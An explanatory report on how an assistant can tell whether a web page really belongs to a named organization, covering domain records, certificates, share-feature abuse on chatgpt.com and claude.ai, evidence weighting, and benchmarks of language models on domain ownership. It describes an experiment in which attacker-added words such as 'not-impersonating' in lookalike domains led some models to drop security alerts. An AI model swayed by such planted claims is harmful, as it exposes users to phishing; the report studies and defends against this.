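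A registration record that names Anthropic is good evidence, but the registrant supplied the name, and registrars check little of what people type. Of the 31 registrars that Nosyk and colleagues tested, 26 sent an email to confirm the customer's email address, but only six checked that the phone number worked, and only seven noticed that a postcode was missing two digits. None of these checks would show whether a customer works for the company they name.

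ICANN's policy slightly deters fraudsters from entering another organization's name in the registration record, because it treats the organization listed there as the domain's holder. A fraudster who enters Anthropic's name gives Anthropic a claim to the domain, though one who expects to abandon the domain within a week may not care.

**The name servers** hold the settings that direct visitors to the website. When a company runs its own name servers, they can be the best evidence in the registration record. Adjibi and colleagues attribute gogle.com to Google because its name servers are subdomains of google.com, and meta.tube to Meta because its name servers belong to facebook.com. A fraudster could enter Google's name servers in a record, but those servers would not direct anyone to the fraudster's page unless Google had set them up to.

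Shared name servers are much weaker evidence that two domains have the same owner. Cloudflare, for instance, provides name servers to a huge number of customers, and unrelated customers can have the same pair. A match is only a reason to look further.

### Why a domain's age is weak evidence

Common security advice is to distrust new domains. This has some basis, because phishers tend to use a domain soon after registering it, as blocklists quickly make it useless. But the evidence for this pattern can be circular. Nosyk and colleagues studied only domains that appeared on a blocklist within 90 days of registration, so their sample cannot show how many phishers use older domains.

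An old creation date proves little. MalwareTips' *Is claude.com legit or a scam?*, an automated report, and URLert's *claude.com*, which draws on WHOIS data, both give claude.com's creation date as 24 May 1995. Anthropic's founders started the company in 2021. Verisign runs .com, and its *The RDAP Initiative* describes a lookup service that anyone can use to compare the 1995 date with the registry's own record.

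Someone other than Anthropic owned claude.com for almost three decades. In *Anthropic Appears to Have Acquired Claude.com*, the domain investor Silver reports that the domain moved from the registrar Network Solutions to MarkMonitor, and that for about a month the site showed only a notice about moving to a new server. Its name servers then changed to the same Cloudflare pair that claude.ai used, and claude.com began redirecting visitors to claude.ai. Silver concluded that Anthropic had bought the domain. MalwareTips dates the purchase to late 2024.

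No single step would have justified that conclusion, because MarkMonitor has many clients, Cloudflare's customers share name servers, and anyone can forward a domain to claude.ai. But it would be a strange coincidence for all three to happen within weeks to a domain called claude.com. The creation date stayed the same because it records when the registration began, not when the domain was last sold, so a fraudster can also buy an old domain and keep its date.

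Anthropic's other main addresses are also older than the company. URLert dates anthropic.com to 2 October 2001 and claude.ai to 4 August 2018. An assistant that expected a company's domain to be no older than the company would reject all three.

Impostors' domains can be old too, as cloude[.]ai showed. MalwareTips' *Is calude.ai safe or a scam?* found in July 2026 that calude[.]ai was also three years old, and 14 of 92 antivirus engines flagged it as malicious. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2017), a study of added-word lookalikes by Kintis and colleagues, found that nearly 60% of the abusive ones lasted more than 1,000 days, according to Mashood and Nabeel. The figure is old, but the fact that a domain has survived for three years does not mean that anyone has checked it and found it harmless.

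A new domain may belong to a company that has just launched a product or is only now protecting an old one. Apple launched its HomeKit software in 2014, and .cam domains became available in late 2016 or soon after, but Apple did not register applehome.cam until June 2022, according to Benjamin and colleagues. The domain would have failed any test based on age on the day Apple registered it.

A domain's age is most useful when it contradicts something on the page. The fake ChatGPT trading platform claimed a million users, but its domain was eight days old. A week-old domain would also be odd for a page that claims to be a company's long-established login page, but normal for a page about a product the company announced last week.

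### What a certificate proves

A web server sends its certificate to each browser that connects. The organization that issues it first checks that the applicant controls the domain, usually by asking them to put a particular file on the website or a particular entry in the domain's settings. Software can do all this in minutes, and several issuers charge nothing.

The padlock that many browsers display means that the connection to the domain in the address bar is secure, which protects a password from anyone listening in on a café's wifi. It doesn't protect the password from whoever runs the site, so the fake ChatGPT download page could show a padlock too. By August 2020, 77.6% of phishing sites had certificates, according to figures that Nosyk and colleagues cite. Google replaced the padlock in Chrome with a neutral icon in 2023 because many people took it to mean that a site was trustworthy.

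According to MalwareTips' reports, claude.com and calude[.]ai both had valid certificates from Let's Encrypt in the summer of 2026, and both used the same version of the encryption protocol. An assistant that looked only at the certificates would have had no reason to prefer claude.com, the real domain.

The certificate for calude[.]ai also had an apparently unrelated address, yen.com.au, as its main name. One certificate can cover many domains, and browsers check the whole list, so a hosting company can put many customers' domains on the same certificate. That probably happened here, and an honest small business could easily have a certificate like this.

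A certificate error is a reason not to type in a password, because the browser cannot confirm that it has reached the right domain. But it is poor evidence about who wrote the page, because errors can also occur when a company forgets to renew its certificate or an office network intercepts the connection.

Some certificates name an organization as well as a domain. For an organization-validated certificate, the issuer also checks that the organization legally exists and that the request came from it. The certificate then includes the organization's name and location, which are useful evidence about who holds the domain. Adjibi and colleagues used such names to identify defensive registrations that companies had put to use for internal services.

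A name in a certificate can still mislead, because company names are not unique. Someone could found a second company called Marlow Labs in another country, register marlow-labs.example and get an accurate certificate for it. An assistant would also have to know where the original company is registered and compare that with the location in the certificate. Few users see any of this, because browsers show the organization's name only in the certificate's details, and some certificates don't include it.

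The absence of an organization's name from a certificate is very weak evidence that a page is fake. The certificate that MalwareTips found on claude.com did not name Anthropic because it came from Let's Encrypt, which issues only basic certificates that don't include an organization's name.

### What certificate logs reveal

Issuers record the certificates they grant in public logs, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates that are missing from these logs. Anyone can search the logs by domain through free services such as crt.sh. The results show which domain names a certificate covers, who issued it and when.

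Companies watch the logs for impostors, because a new certificate for a name like login-marlowlabs.example may appear there before the site has its first victim. Nosyk and colleagues mention this as a risk phishers take when they accept a free certificate. The logs also show brand names used as subdomains. If an obscure domain has certificates for subdomains named after Google, PayPal and Claude, it probably doesn't belong to the companies behind those names, though an assistant should first rule out a hosting service whose customers choose their own subdomains.

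The date of the earliest certificate can help show whether an old domain has a new site. If somebody registered the domain in 2009 but nobody obtained a certificate for it until last Tuesday, the secure site is probably new. Later certificates are weaker evidence of a site's age because sites have to renew them regularly. When MalwareTips scanned calude[.]ai, the three-year-old domain had a two-week-old certificate.

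The certificate logs don't show who owns a domain. Mashood and Nabeel searched crt.sh for domains that matched companies' names, but accepted a new domain as a company's only after checking the domain's registration record. Impostors' certificates go into the same logs as everyone else's, so appearing in a log isn't a sign of approval. A search can also miss subdomains, because a certificate for *.example.com covers them all without listing any.

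### Why companies' own domains look like impostors

Defensive registrations have all the outward features of an attack. Adjibi and colleagues found 19,523 of them, belonging to 447 of the Fortune 500, though almost 200 companies had fewer than ten each.

Benjamin and colleagues looked at 370 brands that phishers often imitate and found 36,027 related domains at 11 registrars that specialize in protecting companies. The most common types had added words or changed endings, so companies often register addresses with some of the same patterns that people learn to distrust. For example, Apple owns appleid.cam, applewallet.cam and icloud.cam. Many careful people would take an address like appleid.cam for a scam, partly because of its ending.

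The registration record can sometimes show which organization a domain belongs to. Adjibi and colleagues attributed mondelez-international.com to the food company Mondelez because the record named the parent company. For kla.net, the organization's name was hidden, but the contact email address ended in kla-tencor.com, which belongs to the chip-equipment maker KLA.

In other cases the registration record is not enough to identify a domain's owner. The researchers suspected that wal-mart.com belonged to Walmart, since several of Walmart's defensive registrations used name servers at that address. But the record hid the registrant, and outside companies ran the domain's own name servers. The researchers therefore labelled it "unknown", even though they had far more data than a chat assistant is likely to gather.

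Some domains that resemble Claude's name are in a similar position. The pages for claude.you, claude.talk and claude.fast on dns.coffee, a site that tracks name servers, show that all three have used MarkMonitor's name servers since 27 August 2025. Anthropic uses MarkMonitor, so these could well be its defensive registrations. But "Claude" is also a common first name, MarkMonitor has many other clients, and none of the three pages lists an owner. The evidence that the domains don't belong to an ordinary phisher is therefore stronger than the evidence that they belong to Anthropic.

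Companies sometimes start using domains that they first registered defensively. Adjibi and colleagues found 432 such domains, including econocophillips.com, where the oil company ConocoPhillips ran an internal application. If an employee asked an assistant about that address, the assistant might well wrongly call it a crude imitation.

Product sites can look just as suspicious, such as Mashood and Nabeel's examples microsoft365.com and paypal-prepaid.com. *Hiding in Plain Sight* urged companies to stop using such names because they make genuine addresses harder to tell from fraudulent ones. It suggested that PayPal could use an address like prepaid.paypal, whose ending the company would control. A subdomain such as prepaid.paypal.com would also work, and customers could check it by reading it from right to left.

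AI companies have added to the confusion by moving between domain endings. Silver notes that OpenAI acquired chat.com and chatgpt.com, and that Perplexity, which started on perplexity.ai, acquired perplexity.com. Someone who knew only the earlier address would see a different ending or an unrelated name.

Published advice and automated checks can both mistake a genuine address for a fake. *Claude phishing domains* states that genuine Claude addresses always end in claude.ai, which would make claude.com a fake. MalwareTips' report on claude.com concludes that the site is safe and belongs to Anthropic, but one of its automated tests warns that the page imitates Anthropic on an unofficial domain, evidently because the test compared the address with an incomplete list. An assistant that read only the warning would repeat a false alarm about one of Anthropic's main addresses.

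| Check | What it proves | Commonest false reading |
|---|---|---|
| Registrable domain | Which domain's holder controls the address | The company's name appears in the address, so the company runs the page |
| Lookalike pattern | The domain resembles the company's name | Only a fraudster would have registered it |
| Registrar | Which business handles the registration | A cheap or popular registrar means an impostor |
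| Registrant | What the holder told the registrar, if the record shows it | A hidden name means the owner has something to hide |
| Creation date | When the current registration began | An old domain is safe and a new one is fraudulent |
| Name servers | Which servers hold the domain's settings | Two domains on the same provider's servers have the same owner |
| Basic certificate | The browser has an encrypted connection to that domain | The padlock means the site is genuine |
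| Organization-validated certificate | The issuer checked that the named organization exists and made the request | A matching name must mean the well-known company |
| Certificate logs | Somebody obtained a certificate for that name on that date | A domain in the logs has passed an inspection |

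## What else ties a page to an organization, and how is the evidence combined?

An assistant can read a page's address correctly, know that the company owns the domain, and still be wrong about who wrote the page. In 2026, attackers put pages on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own domains through features that let customers publish there. In such cases, the assistant needs evidence about the particular page and a way to weigh it against the evidence from the domain.

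### Outsiders' pages on real domains

*LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026) describes a case that Push Security found in May. People who searched for "chatgpt", or for a typo such as "chatgot", saw an ad that linked to a page on chatgpt.com. The page had a notice that the website was unavailable because of high traffic, and a button for downloading the desktop app. An attacker had written the notice and published it through a ChatGPT feature that displays code as a finished page, at an address beginning with chatgpt.com/s/. The button led to openew[.]app, the fake download site that Malwarebytes had analysed. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* (2026), there is no indication that anyone broke into OpenAI.

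The page had two buttons above the notice, "Show code" and "Remix with ChatGPT", which OpenAI would be very unlikely to put on a real outage page. A visitor in a hurry could easily overlook them, and the assistant wouldn't see them if the visitor pasted only the notice into a chat.

Attackers used claude.ai in a similar way. The ad campaign that Trend Micro tracked began in April with pages on GitLab's free hosting service, at addresses such as claude-code-app.gitlab[.]io. On 6 May the operators started sending people to conversations shared on claude.ai, some of which posed as "Apple Support" and told Mac users to paste in a command. From 21 May to 14 June, all the activity Trend Micro observed was on claude.ai. Anthropic banned the accounts and disabled the conversations. Trend Micro reports more than 2,000 victims, but its figures measure traffic, so the number of infected computers is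 unknown.

In July, attackers used an artifact, a document or small program that Claude creates and a user can publish on claude.ai. IT Security Guru's *FakeAgent Campaign* (2026) reports that a Bing ad shown to people looking for "Claude Desktop app" led to an artifact that imitated Anthropic's download page. The download button sent visitors through claude.ai.download-app[.]us, whose registrable domain is download-app[.]us, to a malicious file. The campaign compromised at least 29 organizations in two days, and the artifact had more than 7,100 views before Anthropic removed it.

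The artifact carried Anthropic's standard notice, which Securonix quotes as "Content is user-generated and unverified." TechRadar's *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain* says Anthropic had added this notice to every artifact after earlier frauds. People evidently still downloaded the file, but an assistant that read the notice could have concluded that Anthropic probably didn't write the page.

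*A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a September attack that used a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with their own instructions and shares on chatgpt.com. The attackers called it "Plus 5.6" to make it sound like an OpenAI model. Whatever a visitor typed, it replied that ChatGPT was having availability problems and offered a link to a "backup domain". The link opened a fake Cloudflare check on Google Sites, which also lets anyone publish. The security company Huntress tied at least 40 incidents to the Google Sites page but could confirm that only two had started at the custom GPT. OpenAI reportedly removed the custom GPT on 25 September, and Huntress found another one two days later.

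Huntress has also reported abuse of the sharing feature in Grok, xAI's chatbot, according to 三村 (2026) in *Claude・ChatGPT・Grokの正規ドメインがマルウェア配布の入口に AI共有機能を悪用したサイバー攻撃*. Sophos saw three campaigns against Mac users move from fake download sites to conversations shared on the real ChatGPT site.

Once an assistant has identified the domain, it should check which parts of that domain accept content from the public. ChatGPT users can't publish at chatgpt.com/download, OpenAI's real download page, but they can publish under chatgpt.com/s/. Claude's users can publish under claude.ai/share/ and claude.ai/public/artifacts/. On other companies' sites, the parts open to public content may include forums, app listings, reviews and uploaded files.

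An assistant can't memorize every path where users can publish, but it can often recognize one. Words like "share", "public" and "community" in the address are a hint, and so are a notice about user content or a button for making your own copy. The company's help pages may also explain what users can publish. If the page is user content, the domain is no longer evidence that the company wrote the text. That doesn't make the page harmful, since most people who share a chat just want to show somebody an answer.

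Break-ins are harder to detect because the attacker can use a part of the site that outsiders normally can't change. Maharaj mentions an attack on Ghost, a publishing system, that planted ClickFix pages on more than 700 websites, including subdomains of Harvard, Oxford and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Email has the same weakness, as scammers found a way to send phishing messages from the Microsoft address that delivers genuine login codes.

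### Links from known pages

The most useful further evidence is usually a link from a page that the assistant already knows belongs to the organization. Suppose Marlow Labs' home page has a "Register for our conference" button that leads to a ticketing firm's page at summit-tickets.example. Someone with permission to edit the home page must have wanted visitors to go there, so the link connects the page to Marlow Labs even though the address doesn't. Nearly all organizations link to their other sites, so it is almost always worth looking for such a link. The assistant should reach the home page through an address it already knows, because a "Home" button on the suspect page may lead to another fake.

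The link's position and wording both matter. A link in a customer's post on Marlow's forum only shows that a customer posted it. Companies also link to newspapers, clients and suppliers without authorizing what those sites publish, so "Read the review in the *Gazette*" doesn't make the review Marlow's. A very old link may lead to a domain that the company has let expire and a stranger has since registered.

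A link from the suspect page to the company's real site proves nothing about whether the page is authentic. Anyone can link to openai.com without OpenAI's permission, and impostors have a good reason to do so. VPNCentral's *Fake ChatGPT Download Site Uses Sponsored Search Results* notes that openew[.]app also had a button for a Chrome extension, which led to a legitimate listing. A visitor who tested only that button would have been reassured. Links to the company's real privacy policy or social media accounts aren't evidence of authenticity either.

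### Official lists

Some organizations state directly which domains and accounts belong to them by publishing a list. OpenAI, for example, has a help page, *Verifying Communications from OpenAI*, for identifying its official websites, social media accounts, apps, email domains and phone numbers. Many companies don't publish such a list.

OpenAI's list of authentic domains from which its customers may receive email includes @c-openai.com, which most people would take for a lookalike. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Is @c-openai.com an official openai email domain?*, someone asked about an invitation from that domain to write questions that ChatGPT couldn't answer. One reply concluded that the domain was probably not OpenAI's because its registration record led to Squarespace, which sells websites to the general public.

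The forum is at community.openai.com, so an assistant that trusted everything under openai.com could have cited OpenAI's own domain as evidence for a false alarm about another OpenAI domain.

The list shows that OpenAI sends email from c-openai.com, but it doesn't show that this invitation was genuine, since senders can forge an address. A domain's absence from a company's list is only weak evidence against it, because the staff who launch a campaign site may not think to update a help page.

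### Accounts, filings and news reports

A verified account can connect a page to an organization, but the meaning of "verified" varies. On GitHub, an organization can earn a badge by proving that it controls a domain, so an assistant still has to judge whether that domain belongs to the organization it has in mind. X started selling its blue check mark to subscribers in 2022, and a buyer doesn't have to represent a company. Starting from the company's own list of accounts is safer. OpenAI's list includes four accounts on X: @OpenAI, @OpenAIDevs, @ChatGPTapp and @OpenAINewsroom. A link posted by one of these is good evidence, though weaker than a link on OpenAI's site. In September 2024, somebody hijacked @OpenAINewsroom and used it to promote a fake cryptocurrency.

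A page's popularity doesn't show who runs it. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Trend Micro reports that within 24 hours criminals had created GitHub repositories offering "leaked" copies that contained password-stealing malware. One of these repositories collected 838 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) and 1,060 forks (copies), according to *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign*.

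Companies listed on US stock exchanges usually give their web address in the annual report they file with a government agency, and they also file copies of important press releases, such as quarterly results. An assistant can compare a suspicious announcement with the filed version. Filings seldom mention product pages or campaign sites, though, and most private companies disclose much less. Outsiders can also get false documents into filing systems. In 2015 a fake takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon appeared in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's database and briefly pushed up Avon's share price.

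News reports cover far more announcements than filings do, at least for large AI companies. A report is strongest when the journalist contacted the company or watched its presentation. If the journalist only read the page being checked, the report adds little, because the page could have fooled the journalist too.

### Why ten copies are one source

The coverage of the fake outage notice on chatgpt.com shows how hard it can be to count sources. SC Media's *Attackers use ChatGPT feature to spread malware* draws on an article in Bleeping Computer, a security news site, about Push Security's discovery. eWeek also credits Push. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), a notice on an Azerbaijani government site, names no source, so a reader can't tell whether anyone there investigated. Including Push's own report, five publications covered the fake notice, but Push is the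 only identified origin for the central finding, that the notice was on chatgpt.com.

Malwarebytes is a second source for the claim that openew[.]app distributed malware. It examined the files itself and published its analysis on 28 May, a day before Push. Only Push's investigation covers the page on chatgpt.com.

Copying can also make the facts less clear. Keverenge explains that Huntress could trace only two of the 40 incidents to the custom GPT. Palmer (2026), in *Attackers Combine ChatGPT Feature Abuse With ClickFix to Deliver RAT*, mentions at least 40 infections related to the campaign but omits this detail, so a reader could easily assume that the custom GPT caused all 40. Both articles rely on Huntress, so their agreement on the number 40 doesn't make it more certain.

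An assistant looking for evidence that a page is authentic should check whether its sources are independent. If ten websites say that Marlow Labs has moved to a new domain, they may all have copied one press release, possibly written by an impostor. Shared wording, identical figures and repeated mistakes suggest copying. An article is more likely to be a separate source if it includes a reply from the company, or details that the other articles lack and an explanation of how the author obtained them.

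### Signed files and content credentials

A digital signature lets software check that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that nobody has changed the file since. Windows and macOS check signatures on programs, and large software companies routinely sign theirs. A file offered as the ChatGPT app should have a signature that lists OpenAI as the publisher.

A valid signature from the wrong company is no reassurance. In the artifact case, ClaudeDesktop.exe was a renamed program from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. It loaded a helper file from the same folder that the attackers had tampered with, a trick called sideloading. The same attackers used a signed IBM program to deliver the next stage, and the custom GPT campaign used one signed by Canon. Canon has no reason to sign OpenAI's software, so an assistant told that an installer has a valid signature should ask whose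 it is.

A signature covers only the file, not the page that offers it. An impostor could put OpenAI's genuine, signed installer next to a fake login form. Ordinary web pages don't carry publisher signatures, so signatures mostly help with downloads and some official documents.

Content credentials do a similar job for images, video and audio. They follow a standard from C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or program attaches a signed record of the file's history, which may include the device or software used, the date and later edits. If someone alters the file without updating the record, the record no longer matches it.

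These credentials are much less common than signatures on software. Some cameras and image generators add them, but most pictures on the web have none. Many platforms strip them out when a user uploads a picture, and a screenshot doesn't preserve them. Their absence is therefore almost no evidence about whether a page is authentic.

The presence of content credentials is also easy to misread. OpenAI attaches credentials that name OpenAI to images made with ChatGPT. A fraudster could generate a banner for a fake OpenAI page and truthfully say that OpenAI signed it. The signature would show that OpenAI's software made the picture, but not that OpenAI published the page.

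### Combining the evidence

An assistant often ends up with several signals that point in different directions. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives a way to combine them. It is simplest with odds:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a signal if the page is authentic, divided by the probability of seeing it if the page is an impostor. A ratio above 1 favours authenticity, and one below 1 counts against it. If the signal is equally common on both kinds of page, as a link to the company's real site is, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

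The numbers in this example are invented. A user asks about a page that has Marlow Labs' name on it but is on an unfamiliar domain. To keep things simple, the page is either authentic or an impostor. One in five pages like it is authentic, so the starting odds that it is authentic are 1 to 4. The assistant finds that the domain is nine days old and that its registration record hides the registrant. It then checks whether Marlow's known website links to the page.

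| Evidence | Effect on the odds | Odds that the page is authentic | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Registration nine days ago | Divide by 20 | 1 to 80 | 1.2% |
| Hidden registrant | Divide by 1.5 | 1 to 120 | 0.8% |
| If Marlow's site has no link to the page | Divide by 5 | 1 to 600 | 0.2% |
| If Marlow's site links to the page | Multiply by 1,000 | About 8.3 to 1 | 89% |

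The last two rows are alternatives, and both start from odds of 1 to 120. The probability is the first number in the odds divided by the sum of the two, so odds of 8.3 to 1 give 8.3 divided by 9.3, or about 89%. Whether 89% is high enough depends on what the user is about to do.

Each ratio compares how often a signal appears among authentic pages and among impostor pages. Dividing the odds by 20 would be right if 2% of authentic pages and 40% of impostor pages were on domains that new. Both kinds of owner often hide their names in the domain registration, say 60% of authentic owners and 90% of impostors, so that signal changes the odds only a little.

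The two possible results of the link check differ much more in strength. Suppose Marlow's site links to 80% of the company's authentic pages and, through a break-in or an editor's mistake, to 0.08% of impostor pages. Finding a link then multiplies the odds of authenticity by 1,000 (80% divided by 0.08%). Finding none divides them by only about 5, because a fifth of authentic pages have no link either. So a signal that is hard to fake can be strong evidence when present and fairly weak evidence when missing. An assistant that stopped at the registration record would have put the chance of authenticity below 1% and missed the one check that could reverse the result.

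The starting odds need to be chosen as carefully as the ratios. Odds of 1 to 4 in favour of authenticity might suit pages that people reached through an ad and already found suspicious. For ordinary announcements, 20 to 1 might be more realistic, and the same three pieces of evidence against the page would then leave a probability of authenticity of about 12% instead of 0.2%. The ratios also depend on the kind of page. For a page about a product launched last week, dividing the odds by 20 would lower them far too much.

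Nobody has measured these frequencies for AI companies' pages, so an assistant shouldn't present a result like 89% as a finding. The calculation is more useful for showing which signals matter most and which further check is worth making.

### Signals that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is only correct if each one measures what its signal adds to the signals already counted. Many signals overlap. For example, a domain registered nine days ago will usually have a certificate no more than nine days old, and the Wayback Machine probably won't have a copy of the page. These facts mostly have the same cause, which is that the site is new, so they aren't three independent warnings.

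Suppose the assistant had found the link from Marlow's site and reached 89%. If it then divided the odds by 10 for the new certificate and by 5 for the missing archive copy, the probability would fall to about 14%. It would call a probably authentic page fake because it had counted the site's newness three times. Among nine-day-old domains, authentic sites have new certificates about as often as impostors do, so the correct ratio for the certificate is close to 1.

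Favourable evidence can overlap as well. If one news report multiplies the odds that a page is authentic by 10, ten such reports from separate investigations would multiply them by ten billion, but ten copies of the same report would multiply them by only about 10.

Even two signals from the company itself may not be independent. Marlow's home page and its list of official domains are on the same website, so an intruder who could change one could probably change the other. Finding the new domain on both would therefore not justify multiplying by 1,000 twice. A post from Marlow's established social media account would add more than a second mention on the site, because an impostor would normally have to break into that account separately.

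## How well do language models recognize an organization's real pages?

Language models recognize the main web addresses of most well-known companies but, without tools, few of the other domains those companies own. They do much better when they can look up a domain's registration record. Researchers have mostly tested models on domain names, not whole pages, and the most detailed study used models that their makers have since replaced.

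### A test with 36 brands

Mashood and Nabeel published that study in June 2026. They chose 36 brands that phishers often imitate, including PayPal, Google and TikTok as well as ChatGPT, Claude, OpenAI and Gemini. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three tasks:

- **Listing:** name exactly 50 domains that a brand owns.
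- **Association:** name the brand that a given domain is mainly associated with.
- **Ownership:** answer yes or no to whether a given domain belongs to a given brand.

The ownership task is closest to what an assistant has to decide. For this task and the association task, the researchers collected up to 50 domains that each brand owned and up to 50 that it didn't. The second group was mainly computer-generated lookalikes, plus some very popular sites belonging to other companies.

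The models worked from memory, with a web search tool, with a tool that looked up domain registration records, or with both tools. The lookup tool returned the registrar, the registrant organization and the creation date. The models did not have the lookup tool in the listing task, because they would have needed to know which domains to look up.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in the listing task. On average, 82% of the domains it named from memory passed the researchers' checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 54%, because it did perfectly on some famous brands but made up domains for others. Models did worst on companies that own few domains, such as Fastly, which speeds up other companies' websites. One plausible domain they listed for it, fastly-cdn.net, doesn't exist.

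Models scored as high as 95% in the association task, which measured whether they could name the brand a domain brings to mind, not whether they could tell who owned it. The correct answer for a lookalike of PayPal's domain was "PayPal", even if a criminal had registered it. The lookup tool made some models worse at this task. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on lookalikes fell from 70% to 12% because it gave the name of whoever had registered the domain, which would have been the right thing to look at if the question had been about ownership.

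In the ownership task, the models without a lookup tool recognized only 8% to 26% of the brands' own domains and answered "no" to almost everything.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed domains with 82% precision but recognized from memory only 11% of the domains in the ownership task. Listing was easier because the model could choose the domains it remembered best. The researchers chose the domains for the ownership task, and their lists included obscure defensive registrations.

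### Precision, recall and F1

Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best ownership results when it had both tools. Its answers break down like this:

| | Model answered "yes" | Model answered "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Domain belongs to the brand | 1,203 | 295 |
| Domain doesn't belong to the brand | 1 | 1,794 |

**Precision** is the share of "yes" answers that were right. The model answered "yes" 1,204 times and was right 1,203 times, so its precision was 99.9%.

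**Recall** is the share of the brands' own domains that the model recognized. It recognized 1,203 of 1,498, or 80.3%.

A model with low precision would wrongly clear many domains as authentic, but this model did so once. Low recall leads to false alarms if the assistant treats every "no" as proof of an impostor, which here would have happened for about a fifth of the brands' own domains.

F1 combines the two measures in a single number between 0 and 1:

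F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the table above, F1 is about 0.89. F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so perfect precision can't make up for very low recall. With 100% precision and 10% recall, the ordinary average would be 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18.

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, would have hidden how few of the brands' domains Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized. Working from memory, the model recognized 11.4% of them and correctly rejected 99.5% of the others, which comes to about 59% accuracy on the domains in the table. A program that always answered "no" would get 55% accuracy and an F1 of zero.

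Mashood and Nabeel mostly report macro-F1. They calculated F1 for each brand and then averaged the 36 results, so that Roblox counted as much as Google. (In many other papers, macro-F1 is an average over the possible answers, such as "phishing" and "legitimate".) These are the scores for the ownership task:

| Model | Memory only | Search | Registration lookup | Search and lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
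| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The lookup tool greatly improved every model. Search alone helped two models a little and made the other two worse. With both search and the lookup tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never wrongly attributed a domain to a brand, but it was so cautious that it missed 43% of the brands' own domains.

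### Why the mix of pages matters

A test with equal numbers of genuine and phishing addresses can make a model look far more useful than it would be in practice. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Zero-shot and Few-shot Phishing URL Detection* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested three older models on web addresses alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given no examples, correctly classified 88% of 10,000 addresses, half of which were phishing.

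The researchers then tried sets of 1,000 addresses in which only ten were phishing. On one of these sets, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was again right 88% of the time. But the published averages imply that it flagged 127 addresses, of which only nine were phishing and 118 were false alarms. On the same set, GPT-4o flagged 89 addresses, of which eight were phishing.

The model was still as good at telling the two kinds of address apart, but there were far more genuine addresses for it to misclassify. Most company pages that people bring to an assistant are probably authentic, so an assistant with a similar error rate would raise many more false alarms than correct warnings.

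### Is the lookup result too good?

Mashood and Nabeel worked out the correct answers for the ownership task largely from registration records, by checking whether the registrant's name matched the brand. For some domains, they relied on whether the registrar specializes in protecting brands. The lookup tool gave the models much the same data, so a model with the tool could often repeat the check that had produced the correct answer.

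This probably makes the lookup tool look better than it is. If a company's domain had a hidden registrant and an ordinary registrar, the researchers would often have failed to identify it as the company's, and might even have labeled it as not belonging to the brand. A model that correctly remembered the owner would then have been marked wrong. Real recall with a lookup could therefore be well below 80%.

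Lookups probably still help a lot, since they can supply an owner's name that the model can't produce on its own, but the size of the result is less certain than its direction.

The results with search have the opposite problem, because the search tool often failed. Mashood and Nabeel put the failures at about 5% of all calls and up to 25% in parts of the ownership task, but they also report that the tool returned nothing for about 80% of the domains in one setting. In the listing task, Gemini 2.5 Flash's precision fell from 74% to 5% when it had the search tool, because it made up domains after searches timed out.

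So the study shows what can happen when search breaks, but not how much a working search tool would help. It may help a lot. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) compared the doctors and nursing homes that models recommended with official registries. With search, the share of one model's recommended doctors who matched a registry entry rose from 10.8% to 63.9%. For nursing homes, the share rose from 32.7% to 71.2%. Finding a real doctor is a different task from working out who owns a domain, but both require facts that the model is unlikely to remember.

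The models also had to answer "yes" or "no", without the option of saying "I don't know" as they could in a normal conversation. "No" was a sensible guess for an unfamiliar domain. The 8% to 26% figure therefore shows how little the models remembered, not how often they would tell a user that a company's domain was fake.

### Main addresses are easier

People are more likely to ask about a company's main website than about one of its defensive registrations, and models do much better on main websites. In *ClaimMirage*, Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026) asked five models, without tools, for the official domains of 64 brands, most of them technology and software companies. The models were all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and some were quite small. Each model gave the right domain for between 54 and 61 brands.

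Models that correctly identified an organization's real domain didn't always judge other domains sensibly. In the main experiment, the researchers gave the models made-up domain names, each containing a misspelled brand and the words "developer-test", and asked whether each one should raise a security alert. They then added a claim such as "not-phishing" or "official", which an attacker could just as easily do.

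Any extra word might change a model's answer, so the researchers compared each claim with a harmless term of the same length, such as "not-archived" for "not-phishing". They also varied the instructions and sometimes told the model the brand's real domain.

The claims had a large effect on some models. Llama 3.3 70B raised an alert for 90% of the names with harmless terms but only 45% of those with claims like "not-phishing", even though the prompt included the brand's real domain. The most effective claim was "not-impersonating". For 59 of the 64 brands, it stopped an alert that the harmless term had set off, in both runs of the test.

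Words like "official" and "verified" could make a model more suspicious rather than less. When the prompt didn't mention the brand or its real domain, they raised Llama's alert rate from 32% to 98%. Genuine companies use such words too, so this suspicion may lead a model to flag real pages.

Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models, was almost never misled by either kind of claim when it had the real domain. Supplying that domain is therefore an easy and often useful precaution, though it clearly wasn't enough for Llama. It also helps agents that log in to websites. Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) found in *CredLeakBench* that five of seven models made fewer mistakes of both kinds when they were given the official domain and told to check it.

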